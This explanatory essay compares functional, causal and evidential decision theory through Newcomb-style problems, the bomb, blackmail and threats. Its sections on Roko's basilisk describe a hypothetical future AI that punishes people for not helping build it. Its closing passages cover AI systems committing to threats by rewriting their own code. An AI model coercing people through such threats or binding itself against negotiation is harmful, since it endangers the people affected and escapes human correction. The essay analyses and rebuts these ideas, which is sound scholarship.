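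Yudkowsky and Soares reject a variant in which the agent does choose what kind of agent to be. She considers what would happen if she used each of a list of other decision functions, then copies the one that does best. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the list contains "always take one box" and "always take both". The predictor modelled the function she actually has, so the forecast stays the same whichever function she imagines using. "Always take both" therefore comes out $1,000 ahead, and the variant gives the same advice as CDT unless she goes back to imagining an impossible output from her real function.

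In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent, Fiona, can't simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. This supposition isn't impossible, since such agents exist. If she imagines having been one since before the predictor studied her, the prediction changes through ordinary causes. Schwarz guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for not using this approach, but says they don't give it. The reason may be that it can fail in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Fiona could have had a different character while her twin stayed the same, so imagining a change in her character need not change what her twin does, whereas imagining a different output from the function they share changes what both do.

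Some defenders do say that decision theory is about which source code an agent should run. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post from July 2026, recasts FDT as a promise to oneself. Everyone agrees that it is sometimes useful to bind yourself in advance, as the hitchhiker would like to do in the desert. So the post invites readers to make a "great commitment" now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made it will think at the cash machine that paying is irrational, but will pay because she is committed. The post suggests that this would recommend the same acts as FDT while sounding less absurd, but it does not prefer the framing and suggests that it ultimately fails.

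Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason why the hitchhiker should pay, which is that paying is itself rational. Fiona doesn't need to have promised herself anything, and she is still free to walk past the cash machine. She uses FDT to make that choice, which precommitment would have taken away.

Yudkowsky and Soares do use precommitment as an argument for FDT. Given advance warning, Carl and Eve would both bind themselves to take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, they argue, it must also be rational to act predictably as though you had, without the trouble and expense of doing so. A causal decision theorist can reply that the cases differ, because binding yourself causes the predictor to fill the box, while leaving $1,000 behind once the box is full causes nothing good. Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who both defend CDT, accept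 that a rational agent's plans and later choices can conflict in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory that advises people to stop following it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice.

### The bomb

Fiona leaves the transparent Newcomb problem with a million dollars, but in MacAskill's best-known objection, the agent knows that following FDT will kill her.

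An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the forecast was Right. The predictor's forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note saying that the forecast was Right and the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, but FDT recommends taking Left.

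Suppose the agent would pay $10 million to avoid burning to death. If her output on seeing a bomb is "Right", the predictor almost certainly foresees this and plants one, so she loses $100. If her output is "Left", the predictor almost certainly leaves the box empty and she loses nothing. She burns only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of one in a trillion trillion, so her average loss is far less than a trillionth of a dollar. "Right" would be the better output only if burning to death were worse for her than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars.

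With these values, FDT recommends Left only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 times. If the predictor were wrong once in 1,000 times, "Left" would cost $10,000 on average and "Right" just under $100, so Fiona would take Right.

This objection is not a misreading. Fiona sees the bomb, believes it is there and expects to burn. MacAskill says that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. He adds that he could make the same point about an agent who is nearly certain, in case nobody should ever be completely certain.

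MacAskill's principle also rules out leaving $1,000 next to a box you can see is full, or paying the driver once you are safe. So someone who rejects FDT because of the bomb but thinks a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay needs a narrower principle.

One reply is that his description doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. A comment under his essay points out that if the simulation saw no bomb, the agent should take Right, and that UDT agrees. So does FDT. The forecast then depends on what Fiona would do with an empty Left box, and she would take Left. Her choice on seeing a bomb affects only what happens to her, so she takes Right and pays the $100. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. FDT still recommends Left in that version, so the reply doesn't answer his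 objection.

A second reply accepts that FDT recommends Left and defends it. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. MacAskill's problem includes a predictor with a known error rate, so most agents who would take Left never meet a bomb. The commenter proposes judging a choice by how it does across all of these possibilities, and by that standard taking Left is clearly best. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge an agent by how well she does in worlds she isn't in. Both sides accept the same calculation but disagree about whether the agent should still give weight to possibilities that she now knows did not happen.

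### Could the agent be the simulation?

Some defenders answer that she doesn't know this. If the predictor forecasts by running a simulation, and the simulated agent sees the same scene as the real one, then an agent looking at a full box can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, her choice will cause the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, even Carl has a reason to take one box, because he might be the simulation. If he is, taking one box gets the real Carl $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If he is the real Carl, it costs him $1,000. Ignoring the predictor's errors, he should take one box if he cares about the real Carl's money and there is more than a 0.1% chance that he is the simulation.

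The argument works much less well for the bomb. Taking Left saves the real Carl only $100 if this Carl is the simulation, and kills this Carl if he is real. Suppose the simulation also sees a bomb. If Carl expects to take Right, then the simulation takes Right and the real Carl faces a bomb too. Carl should then think he is about equally likely to be the simulation or the real Carl, and saving $100 isn't worth a 50% chance of burning to death. If he expects to take Left, then the real Carl almost never faces a bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly the simulation and can safely take Left. The argument therefore supports whichever choice Carl already expected to make, and can't show that he should take Left.

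*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay published on 29 June 2026, rejects the simulation reply for two other reasons. First, an agent knows that she is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. Second, these problems assume that the agent is selfish, and a selfish simulation would not care what happens to the real person.

Defenders have an answer to each objection. If consciousness affects what the agent chooses, a simulation without it will predict her choice poorly, and the predictor would not be so accurate. An agent can also be unsure whether she is the real person and still care only about that person's life and money. The second answer adds to the problem, though, because it changes what the agent wants.

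FDT doesn't require an agent to suspect that she is a simulation. The driver in the desert predicts whether Fiona, the hitchhiker, will pay by reading her face, and need not simulate anyone. Fiona pays even though she is certain that she is real, because the driver's prediction depends on the output of her decision function.

### Useful dispositions and rational acts

The bomb example illustrates a more general charge that FDT confuses useful dispositions with rational acts. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* grants that something like FDT may describe which dispositions are good to have, or how to program an AI, but argues that decision theory is about what it is rational to do at the time of choosing. The forum post *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* likewise says, "Decision theories are not about what kind of agent you want to be."

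In the 2026 essay's own example, a predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. Her predictions are right 99.9% of the time, and she wakes you only if she predicts that you would cut it off. You have now been awake for thirty years. Under FDT, you should cut off your leg if being awake is worth enough to you.

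This case has the same structure as the hitchhiker, except that the agent loses a leg instead of $1,000 and nobody receives anything. With no driver to thank and no promise to keep, giving up the leg lacks most of the appeal of paying the driver. The example therefore helps check how much of the intuition in favour of paying comes from FDT's reasoning and how much from gratitude.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents you count. If 10,000 agents of each kind face the transparent Newcomb problem, about 9,900 FDT agents find box B full and leave with $1,000,000 each, while about 9,900 CDT agents find it empty and leave with $1,000 each. FDT agents are far richer as a group. But among agents who find the box full, the roughly 100 CDT agents get $1,001,000 each, $1,000 more than the FDT agents.

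A critic can also describe a world in which any given theory does badly. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and roving bands who beat up FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any theory can be punished this way, and claim only that FDT does best when payoffs depend on what the agent does in the problem at hand and not on how she decides.

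They also appeal to what we would want for people we love. They say everybody would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, so it would be strange if some other theory were correct and her parents had to hide the textbooks from her. MacAskill replies that what he would want for her depends on the world she lives in. If he could see what was in the boxes and she couldn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both.

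He thinks CDT can account for what is attractive about FDT if we apply it to characters as well as acts. On this view, which he calls Global CDT, it is right to be the sort of person who pays the driver, because that gets you rescued, but the act of not paying is also right, because it saves you $1,000. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* objects that this helps only if your character already covers the situation you are in. Someone who had never imagined being stranded in a desert would have no disposition to rely on, but could still apply FDT for the first time at the cash machine.

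Schwarz suggests that someone who wanted to build a successful agent could also get some of the benefits by giving it different desires instead of a different decision theory. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate with her twin, and one who hates breaking her word enough will pay the driver. Either agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

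### Procreation

Someone could agree that useful dispositions are what matter and still reject FDT because of another of Schwarz's cases. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing they would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, there would be a good chance that the man would not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children.

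Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life as a miserable parent 80, and not existing 0. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his father followed FDT, and assumes that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. Under FDT, staying childless has an expected value of 50, because it goes with a 50% chance of not existing and a 50% chance of a life worth 100. Having children is worth 80. A CDT agent in his place would stay childless, because he already exists and 100 is more than 80.

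Unlike the earlier cases, this one involves no predictor, and nobody has responded to the man's character. His father's choice depended on what FDT recommends in general, so if the man had followed CDT, his father would still have had him, and he would have had a better life. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this situation do much worse than CDT agents, even when we judge them by their dispositions.

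A defender could answer that the comparison is unfair because it gives the CDT agent an FDT father. A CDT father who faced the same choice would have stayed childless, and his son would not exist to enjoy the better life. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl can win it, so they would compare her results with Carl's in a game that uses a copy of Carl instead. But they admit they don't know a principled way to make such swaps in general. Even if the swap is fair, Schwarz can still object that the man in his example already exists and is choosing a miserable life to secure his existence, which he cannot now lose.

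## Do they recommend giving in to threats?

Under FDT, an agent refuses when someone threatens her only because they expect her to yield. TDT's advice is less clear once a threat has been made, but Yudkowsky has said since 2010 that agents should ignore blackmail. The idea that these theories recommend giving in comes mostly from a LessWrong post about a future AI, now called Roko's basilisk, and from retellings of it.

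### What Roko posted

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He was writing for people who gave money to reduce existential risks, such as human extinction, and who hoped for a powerful and benevolent AI. He suggested that this AI might punish donors who had known about the risks but had not given all their disposable income. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, he reasoned that donors who expected the punishment would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely.

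Roko thought that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that people should obey one. He meant the post to criticize Yudkowsky's ideas about what goals to give an AI. He suggested that worried donors buy a lottery ticket and resolve to donate any winnings, on the theory that every ticket wins in some branch of the quantum universe.

RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki, quotes Roko's post in its critical article *Roko's basilisk*. Roko notes that a donor could give more to avoid punishment, but that if she thinks like that, the AI is "even more likely to want to punish" her. By the same reasoning, the AI has no reason to threaten a donor who would not give more out of fear.

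Yudkowsky responded with an angry comment, partly in capitals, in which he called Roko an idiot. He deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours of the post's publication. He also banned the subject from the forum until October 2015.

In the comment, Yudkowsky wrote that the obvious solution was to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", though he admitted that nobody could prove this formally without a better worked-out version of TDT. (An acausal trade is a bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other.) The comment is easy to misread because he also told people not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, which made it sound as though anyone who accepted his theory was in danger.

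His later statements are consistent with this. RationalWiki quotes him as saying his decision theories imply that "rational agents ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)". He has called the deletion a huge mistake. He says he never believed Roko's version, but he worried that someone might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit in exposing readers to the idea.

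### How the misreading spread

The ban on discussing Roko's argument also hid the objections to it. According to LessWrong, most commenters had rejected his reasoning because an AI that already exists gains nothing by torturing people for their past decisions. With the discussion gone, RationalWiki became the main source on it for several years, and outsiders took the ban as a sign that LessWrong users believed the argument.

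In 2014, David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that if you have committed yourself to TDT, "thinking about this sort of trade literally makes it more likely to happen". He explained that the AI would blackmail you if it saw that blackmail would get you to help it. This is true, but it doesn't show that blackmail works on people who follow TDT. A TDT agent who accepts Auerbach's explanation has a reason to be someone who would not give in to blackmail.

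Other outlets changed the story in different ways. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* has the AI use TDT. This is closer to Roko's argument, but readers can easily assume that a theory that lets an AI make the threat must also recommend that the victim comply. Roko's AI was supposed to be benevolent, but in The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, helping to create the AI guarantees our obsolescence, and refusing to help may bring eternal punishment.

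It is hard to say how many people took the threat seriously. RationalWiki reports a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community in which 1,606 people said whether the basilisk had ever made them anxious. About 79% said no, 9% said yes, and 12% said yes, but only because they worry about everything. The respondents were volunteers, and someone can feel anxious about the basilisk without thinking that TDT recommends obeying it.

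### The baron and the countess

The misreading may also have an earlier source. In March 2010, four months before Roko's post, *The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) described a model of blackmail in which the victim pays. Yudkowsky had presented the model at a workshop.

A baron and a countess have had an affair. If it becomes public, each loses 100 units of utility. The baron can demand money to keep quiet. If she pays, she loses 10 units and he gains 10. He can choose among four tactics and can work out how she would respond to each.

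| The baron's tactic | If the countess responds to his tactic as a fixed fact | If the countess never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet whatever she does | She doesn't pay; both get 0 | Both get 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | She doesn't pay; both lose 100 | Both lose 100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | She doesn't pay; both get 0 | Both get 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | She pays; he gains 10 and she loses 10 | Both lose 100 |

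Armstrong's countess is the one in the middle column. She works out which tactic the baron has chosen, treats it as a fact she cannot influence, and picks her best response. The baron foresees this, so he chooses the tactic in the last row and gets his money. He never has to carry out the threat, so how much that would hurt him doesn't matter.

Armstrong's post can easily seem to show that TDT agents pay blackmailers, because it calls both the baron and the countess rational and has them exchange source code. Yudkowsky objected, in a comment under the post that is evidently his own, that the model only shows that a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. He said she could also just decide not to pay, whatever the baron does. He thought the most likely solution was "respond to offers, not to threats".

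The right-hand column shows why this helps her. If the baron foresees that she will never pay, he would lose 100 by blackmailing her, so he does better by keeping quiet, and she loses nothing. An FDT agent in her place compares losing 10 with losing nothing, because the baron's tactic depends on what he expects her to do. Armstrong's countess instead compares losing 10 with losing 100, as a CDT agent would.

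### Where Roko's argument fails

Roko's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A future AI will want people in its past to have done more to bring about a good outcome.
2. It could adopt a policy of punishing those who knew about the risks and did too little.
3. Those people can predict this policy before the AI exists.
4. If they predict it, they will do what the AI wants.
5. The policy therefore gets the AI more help, so an AI that follows TDT will adopt it.

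The worry is correct that the AI would need something like TDT to have a reason to punish anyone. By the time it exists, people have already given their money or kept it, so a CDT agent in its position would see no benefit in punishment. A TDT agent might, because the donors' predictions depended on the output of its decision function. LessWrong points out that an agent who can commit to keeping a costly promise can also commit to carrying out a costly threat.

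But the fourth step describes what Carl, the CDT agent, would do, and does not come from TDT. If Carl is sure that the AI will exist and will punish him unless he gives, he believes giving will cause him to escape punishment, so he gives as long as the punishment is bad enough.

Fiona, who follows FDT, asks what the AI would do if her decision function yielded "refuse". Suppose punishing her would cost the AI a dollar. The threat gets the AI her money for free if she would give in, but if she would refuse, the AI gets nothing and wastes a dollar by carrying it out. An AI that can predict her refusal therefore has no reason to adopt a policy of threatening her, so she refuses and keeps her money.

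Roko's argument is circular. The AI has a motive to threaten people only if they would yield, and they have a reason to yield only if the AI would carry out the threat. A TDT agent is supposed to take such connections into account when deciding how to respond.

The third step is doubtful for a different reason. In a 2014 discussion on Reddit, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. The AI would also prefer to be believed without using any resources to carry out the threat. To rule out a bluff, a donor would need very detailed knowledge of an AI that does not exist yet.

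These obstacles protect people whatever decision theory they follow, so the basilisk's failure doesn't depend on a complete theory of blackmail, which nobody has. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that TDT or its relatives give in to blackmail, but defining a blackmail-free equilibrium is still an unsolved problem.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas". A case called mechanical blackmail shows how they do this, and it involves no speculation about future AI.

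A blackmailer has information that would harm both her and the agent if published. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the agent can stop it only by paying the blackmailer $1,000. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor, and she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving her letter. If the agent receives the letter, should the agent pay?

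Carl pays, because the program is already running and paying $1,000 will stop it from costing him $1,000,000. In XOR blackmail he refused, because his money could not affect the termites. Eve, who follows EDT, also pays, since learning that she had refused would be much worse news. The blackmailer can foresee that both will pay, so it is safe to threaten them.

Fiona considers what her decision function should output when a letter arrives.

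| Output on receiving a letter | Does the blackmailer run the program? | Fiona's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | $1,000 |
| Refuse | No | $0 |

She chooses "refuse". The $1,000,000 loss does not appear in the table because a perfect predictor never sends a letter to anyone who would refuse. Carl would also like to be in the bottom row. Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, he would pay almost $1,000 for a contract that made it impossible for him to pay her, but the contract is worthless to him once the letter has arrived.

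Fiona refuses a demand she never receives in the sense that her function would output a refusal if given the input "a letter has arrived". Similarly, what a calculator would show for 6288 + 1048 is a fact about the calculator even if nobody ever types in that sum, and someone who knows this fact can act on it. The blackmailer likewise acts on what Fiona's function would output.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds a problem here with how Yudkowsky and Soares describe their theory. They often write as if FDT asks what would happen if the agent performed a certain act. But if Fiona were to refuse the demand, she would have to have received one, whereas FDT evaluates refusing by considering a situation in which there is no letter and nothing to refuse. Schwarz therefore recommends saying that the agent supposes her theory gives a certain output for a certain problem, rather than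 that she considers what would happen if she acted differently. This fits the FDT formula, which intervenes on the output and not on the act.

TDT's advice is less clear because, as with the transparent boxes, it depends on whether the agent holds fixed what she has observed. If she does, she pays, like Carl. So there is some basis for saying that TDT gives in to a threat that has already arrived. There is much less basis for saying that it gives in to the basilisk, since Roko's donors have received no threat. They have only their own prediction of what the AI will do, and the AI's policy depends on what it expects them to do.

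### Schwarz's $1 demand

On the traditional view, refusing to pay blackmailers is useful but irrational. In Schwarz's example, a woman called Stormy has discovered an indiscretion by a man called Donald. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out and they both suffer. He does better by paying, and Stormy blackmails him because she knows this. If she knew he was irrational enough to refuse, she would leave him alone.

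Schwarz then describes a scenario meant to make the case for paying as strong as possible. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people react but not infallible, so even someone who follows FDT might receive her demand. You are also certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing now will not deter anyone in the future.

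Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He does not see how this is relevant to someone already being blackmailed, for whom "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

His objection is that refusing is bad advice, which assumes that FDT recommends refusing. Anyone who agrees with him therefore accepts that FDT does not tell people to give in.

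One of FDT's defenders replies in a comment that the blackmailer will seldom make a mistake, so people who would refuse still come out ahead. Suppose that being ruined is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer wrongly threatens one in every ten million people who would refuse. Among ten million such people, one is ruined, for an average loss of 10 cents. Among ten million people who would pay, everyone receives the demand and loses $1. (If the blackmailer made this mistake more than once in a million times, paying would be cheaper on average, and FDT would recommend it.)

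Schwarz accepts that refusing often does better on average, but he thinks it matters which agents you count, as with the transparent boxes. He would rather compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. In his blackmail case, that means looking only at people who have received the demand. Of these people, those who pay lose $1 each, and those who refuse are ruined.

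Another defender argues that Schwarz shouldn't assume that the person in the story is real. On this view, if you would refuse, you are probably reading about a hypothetical version of yourself in a situation that almost never happens. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. But Fiona can be just as sure that she is real and still follow FDT, as in Parfit's hitchhiker.

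Schwarz acknowledges that he can't prove that his verdict is right, or that his test is better, from premises both sides accept. Defenders of FDT can't prove their verdict or the merits of their test that way either.

His suggestion of changing an agent's desires instead of her decision theory works here too. If Donald were proud enough to prefer ruin for both of them to paying Stormy, CDT would recommend refusing, and a blackmailer who knew this would have no reason to threaten him. This pride would make him refuse even when his refusal could not have affected whether she threatened him. Fiona, who has no such pride, would pay the dollar in that situation.

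## Do they recommend refusing every threat?

FDT recommends paying some blackmailers and nearly every mugger, though some of its admirers believe that anyone who follows it never gives in. Fiona, an FDT agent, refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail, where a perfect predictor threatens to publish a damaging secret, but her refusal depends on the numbers in that case. With different numbers, the same formula would recommend paying.

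### The slogan

The forum post *Iran and FDT* says the theory offers one of the strongest formal arguments that you should "never give in to blackmail or threats". The argument is that if you never give in, people will know not to blackmail you. Yudkowsky's own remarks about rational agents ignoring blackmail sound just as absolute.

The post's author considers Iran the closest real example of a state that follows this advice, and asks why it has done so badly. One suggested reason is that American administrations change every four to eight years, and a new one may wrongly expect Iran to give in. Another is that Iran's opponents have their own interests in its nuclear programme and its regional allies, so they aren't simply blackmailers. Both are reasons to doubt that refusing makes threats much rarer, and an FDT agent with such doubts will often give in, though the author presents them as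 ways FDT's reasoning fails in practice.

A commenter under the post asks people to stop saying that FDT recommends never giving in to threats. According to the commenter, this holds only for threats from people who can simulate you well enough and whose behaviour depends on the simulation, which "almost never applies". The commenter traces the absolute version to *planecrash*, a web novel Yudkowsky co-wrote that describes a fictional society with its own decision theory. The correction is right, but "almost never" is too strong, because how well the threatener has to predict you depends on how much she demands.

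### When refusing is worth it

Yudkowsky and Soares work out what Fiona does in mechanical blackmail if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse. If Fiona would pay, she always receives the threat and loses $1,000. If she would refuse, publication costs her 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, on average. So she refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her.

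They add that she pays if the chance of error is "0.011%". This must be a misprint, since refusing would then cost her only $110 on average, and paying is cheaper only when the chance of error is above 0.1%. They probably meant 0.11%, which puts the average cost of refusing at $1,100.

Their paper has no general rule for threats, but the same sums give one. Let *D* be the demand and *H* the harm that follows a refusal. Let *s* be the probability that Fiona receives the threat if she would pay, and *r* the probability that she receives it if she would refuse. Someone who would pay loses *s* × *D* on average, and someone who would refuse loses *r* × *H*. She should therefore refuse if

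$$r \times H < s \times D$$

This is the same as requiring *r*/*s* to be smaller than *D*/*H*. In mechanical blackmail, the harm is 1,000 times the demand, so refusing is worth it only if it makes the threat more than 1,000 times less likely. If someone instead demands $40 and threatens harm worth $100, Fiona should refuse as long as refusers receive fewer than 40% as many threats as payers. A threatener who is a fairly poor judge of character could be that selective without simulating anybody.

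A blackmailer who sometimes threatens refusers by mistake can also extract some money. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs Fiona $900 on average, so Fiona won't pay $1,000 but would pay $899.

The rule assumes that paying prevents the harm and that nothing else depends on Fiona's choice. If the blackmailer might take the money and publish anyway, she has to add that expected loss to the cost of paying. The rule applies only to FDT, because a TDT agent may treat the threat's arrival as fixed.

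### Muggers and bluffers

Suppose a mugger waits in an underpass and threatens whoever comes along. He demands $100, and refusing means an injury that Fiona would pay $50,000 to avoid. He doesn't know or care how she makes decisions, so *r* equals *s*. If he is there on one walk in 1,000, paying costs her an average of $0.10 per walk and refusing costs $50, so she pays. In her diagram, no arrow runs from her decision function to the mugger's choice of victim, just as none ran to the prediction when the predictor looked only at eye colour.

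If the mugger avoided people who looked stubborn, she would still pay unless he was extremely good at spotting them. The injury is 500 times as bad as losing the money, so refusing would be better only if he threatened refusers less than 1/500 as often as payers.

Threateners don't always carry out their threats. Suppose a criminal emails everyone in a leaked database, including Fiona, and threatens to release their private photographs unless they each pay $500. The release would cost Fiona $20,000, but only 1% of such threats are real. Her expected loss from refusing is $200, so she should refuse. If 5% were real, her expected loss would be $1,000 and she should pay.

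| The threat | Average loss if she would pay | Average loss if she would refuse | Fiona (FDT) | Carl (CDT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers | $1,000 | $900 | Refuses | Pays |
| Blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.11% of refusers | $1,000 | $1,100 | Pays | Pays |
| Mugger threatens everyone alike | $0.10 | $50 | Pays | Pays |
| Mass email, 1% of threats real | $500 | $200 | Refuses | Refuses |

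Fiona and Carl differ only in the top row. Carl ignores the email too, because the threat is probably empty. He will also refuse a bully he expects to meet again if giving in would invite more demands. So refusing to pay ransoms is not evidence that a company or government follows FDT.

The law can also help Carl. The forum post *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”* quotes the economist's observation that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims. In mechanical blackmail, a fine of more than $999,000 for paying would make Carl refuse, and a blackmailer who foresaw this would leave him alone.

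### Rescuers and rocks

Fiona refuses the perfect blackmailer but pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, although both ask for $1,000 because they expect her to pay. Being someone who would pay leads the driver to rescue her and the blackmailer to target her. The rescue is worth $1,000 because it saves her life, but the blackmail only costs her money, so she does better by being someone who would refuse it. The same FDT formula gives both answers, so she doesn't need separate rules for offers and threats.

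Natural dangers don't depend on anyone's policy. Suppose Fiona drives along a mountain road that has a 5% chance of being blocked by a landslide. If it is blocked, she can pay a farmer $50 to clear the rocks or take a detour that costs her $200. A policy of paying costs her $2.50 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10, so she pays.

Now suppose the farmer is a good judge of drivers and pushes rocks onto the road himself when he expects one who will pay. If Fiona would pay, the chance of a blocked road rises to 60%, and she loses $30 on average. If she would refuse, the chance stays at 5%, and she loses $10 on average. She should refuse, even though the rocks, the price and the detour are the same as before.

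This makes it hard to define "threat" precisely enough for the slogan to be useful. A contributor to the forum discussion *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* argues that you can't tell threats from trades by payoffs alone. People often say that a threat leaves you worse off than some default, but the default is unclear once bargaining has begun. Without one, not harming somebody looks the same as doing them a favour, as in the "charitable gift of not blowing up your car". The contributor suspects that we simply call a demand "blackmail" when intuition tells us not to cooperate. If so, anyone following the rule "don't respond to blackmail" must rely mostly on intuition to decide which demands to refuse.

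In 1984, Derek Parfit proposed a test for distinguishing threats from warnings. Suppose I say that I will do something unless you do as I ask. My statement is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse only for you. A landlord who says he will evict a tenant for not paying is giving a warning, because he can let the flat to someone who will pay. Mechanical blackmail is a threat because publication also hurts the blackmailer.

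But suppose a blackmailer could sell Fiona's secret to a newspaper for $500 and asks her for $1,000 instead. By Parfit's test this is only a warning, since the blackmailer gains by carrying it out. If the blackmailer came across the secret by chance and would sell it anyway, Fiona should pay. If the blackmailer went looking for it only because she expected Fiona to pay more than the newspaper, Fiona might have kept the secret safe by being someone who would refuse. So Fiona should consider whether the danger depends on how she would respond.

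She can work this out without deciding what counts as a threat, so the problem with the definition affects the slogan but not FDT. But she needs to estimate *r* and *s*, which is hardest when the person making the threat reasons as she does.

### When neither side backs down

Suppose Fiona is the countess in Armstrong's model, who can pay the baron 10 or risk a scandal in which each of them would lose 100. Some barons are stubborn and threaten everyone, while the rest threaten only people who would pay. Fiona therefore loses 10 if she is someone who would pay, whereas if she would refuse, she loses 100 when the baron is stubborn and nothing otherwise. By the rule above, she should refuse if fewer than one baron in ten is stubborn.

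This treats the number of stubborn barons as given, like the chance of a landslide. But the barons may have made themselves stubborn because they expected countesses to pay stubborn barons. In that case, fewer barons would be stubborn if her function yielded "refuse", which is a reason to refuse even if stubborn barons are now common.

A baron who follows FDT can reason about her in the same way. She refuses because she expects barons to give up when they foresee a refusal. He thinks that if his decision function yielded "threaten anyway", she would have foreseen that and paid. Each draws a diagram with an arrow from their own decision function to the other's policy. If both act on their diagrams, he threatens, she refuses, and each loses 100.

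FDT as written doesn't specify whose diagram is right. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT works equally well with one agent or several, but their blackmailers only predict and respond. In a footnote, they say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of an act, but they set it aside because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Choosing policies would not settle this case, since the baron and the countess could each choose a policy of never backing down.

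Kokotajlo (2019) described the general difficulty in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each wants to do it first. If both throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

By "first," Kokotajlo means that one agent commits before learning what the other has committed to, and the other learns of that commitment before choosing. The first agent doesn't have to commit earlier in time. An agent can therefore benefit from not listening to the other. Schelling gives the everyday example of a business that hires a collection agency, which keeps its debtors' pleas and threats from reaching it.

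Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with agents who look only at consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options by behaving badly. Such agents make threats when they expect them to work, and give in to credible ones. They also have a reason to become updateless as early as possible. He likens this to making many commitments at once, so they may commit before they have thought enough.

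Even agents who want only to resist bullying could end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies but use different standards of fairness. For example, suppose systems A and B can each gain at most 100 from a deal. B can get the full 100 if A takes no more than 50, but B loses two units for each unit A takes beyond that. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives A 50 and B 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, gives each about 67. If A insists on 67 and B on 100, no deal satisfies both.

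He presents this as a risk, not the likely outcome, and says he is not certain the problem is big. He expects AI systems to make commitments more easily than people, because a system could bind itself by changing its code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have committed to it.

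### Giving in some of the time

A common reply is to reject unfair demands only some of the time, and more often the more unfair they are. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer an even split.

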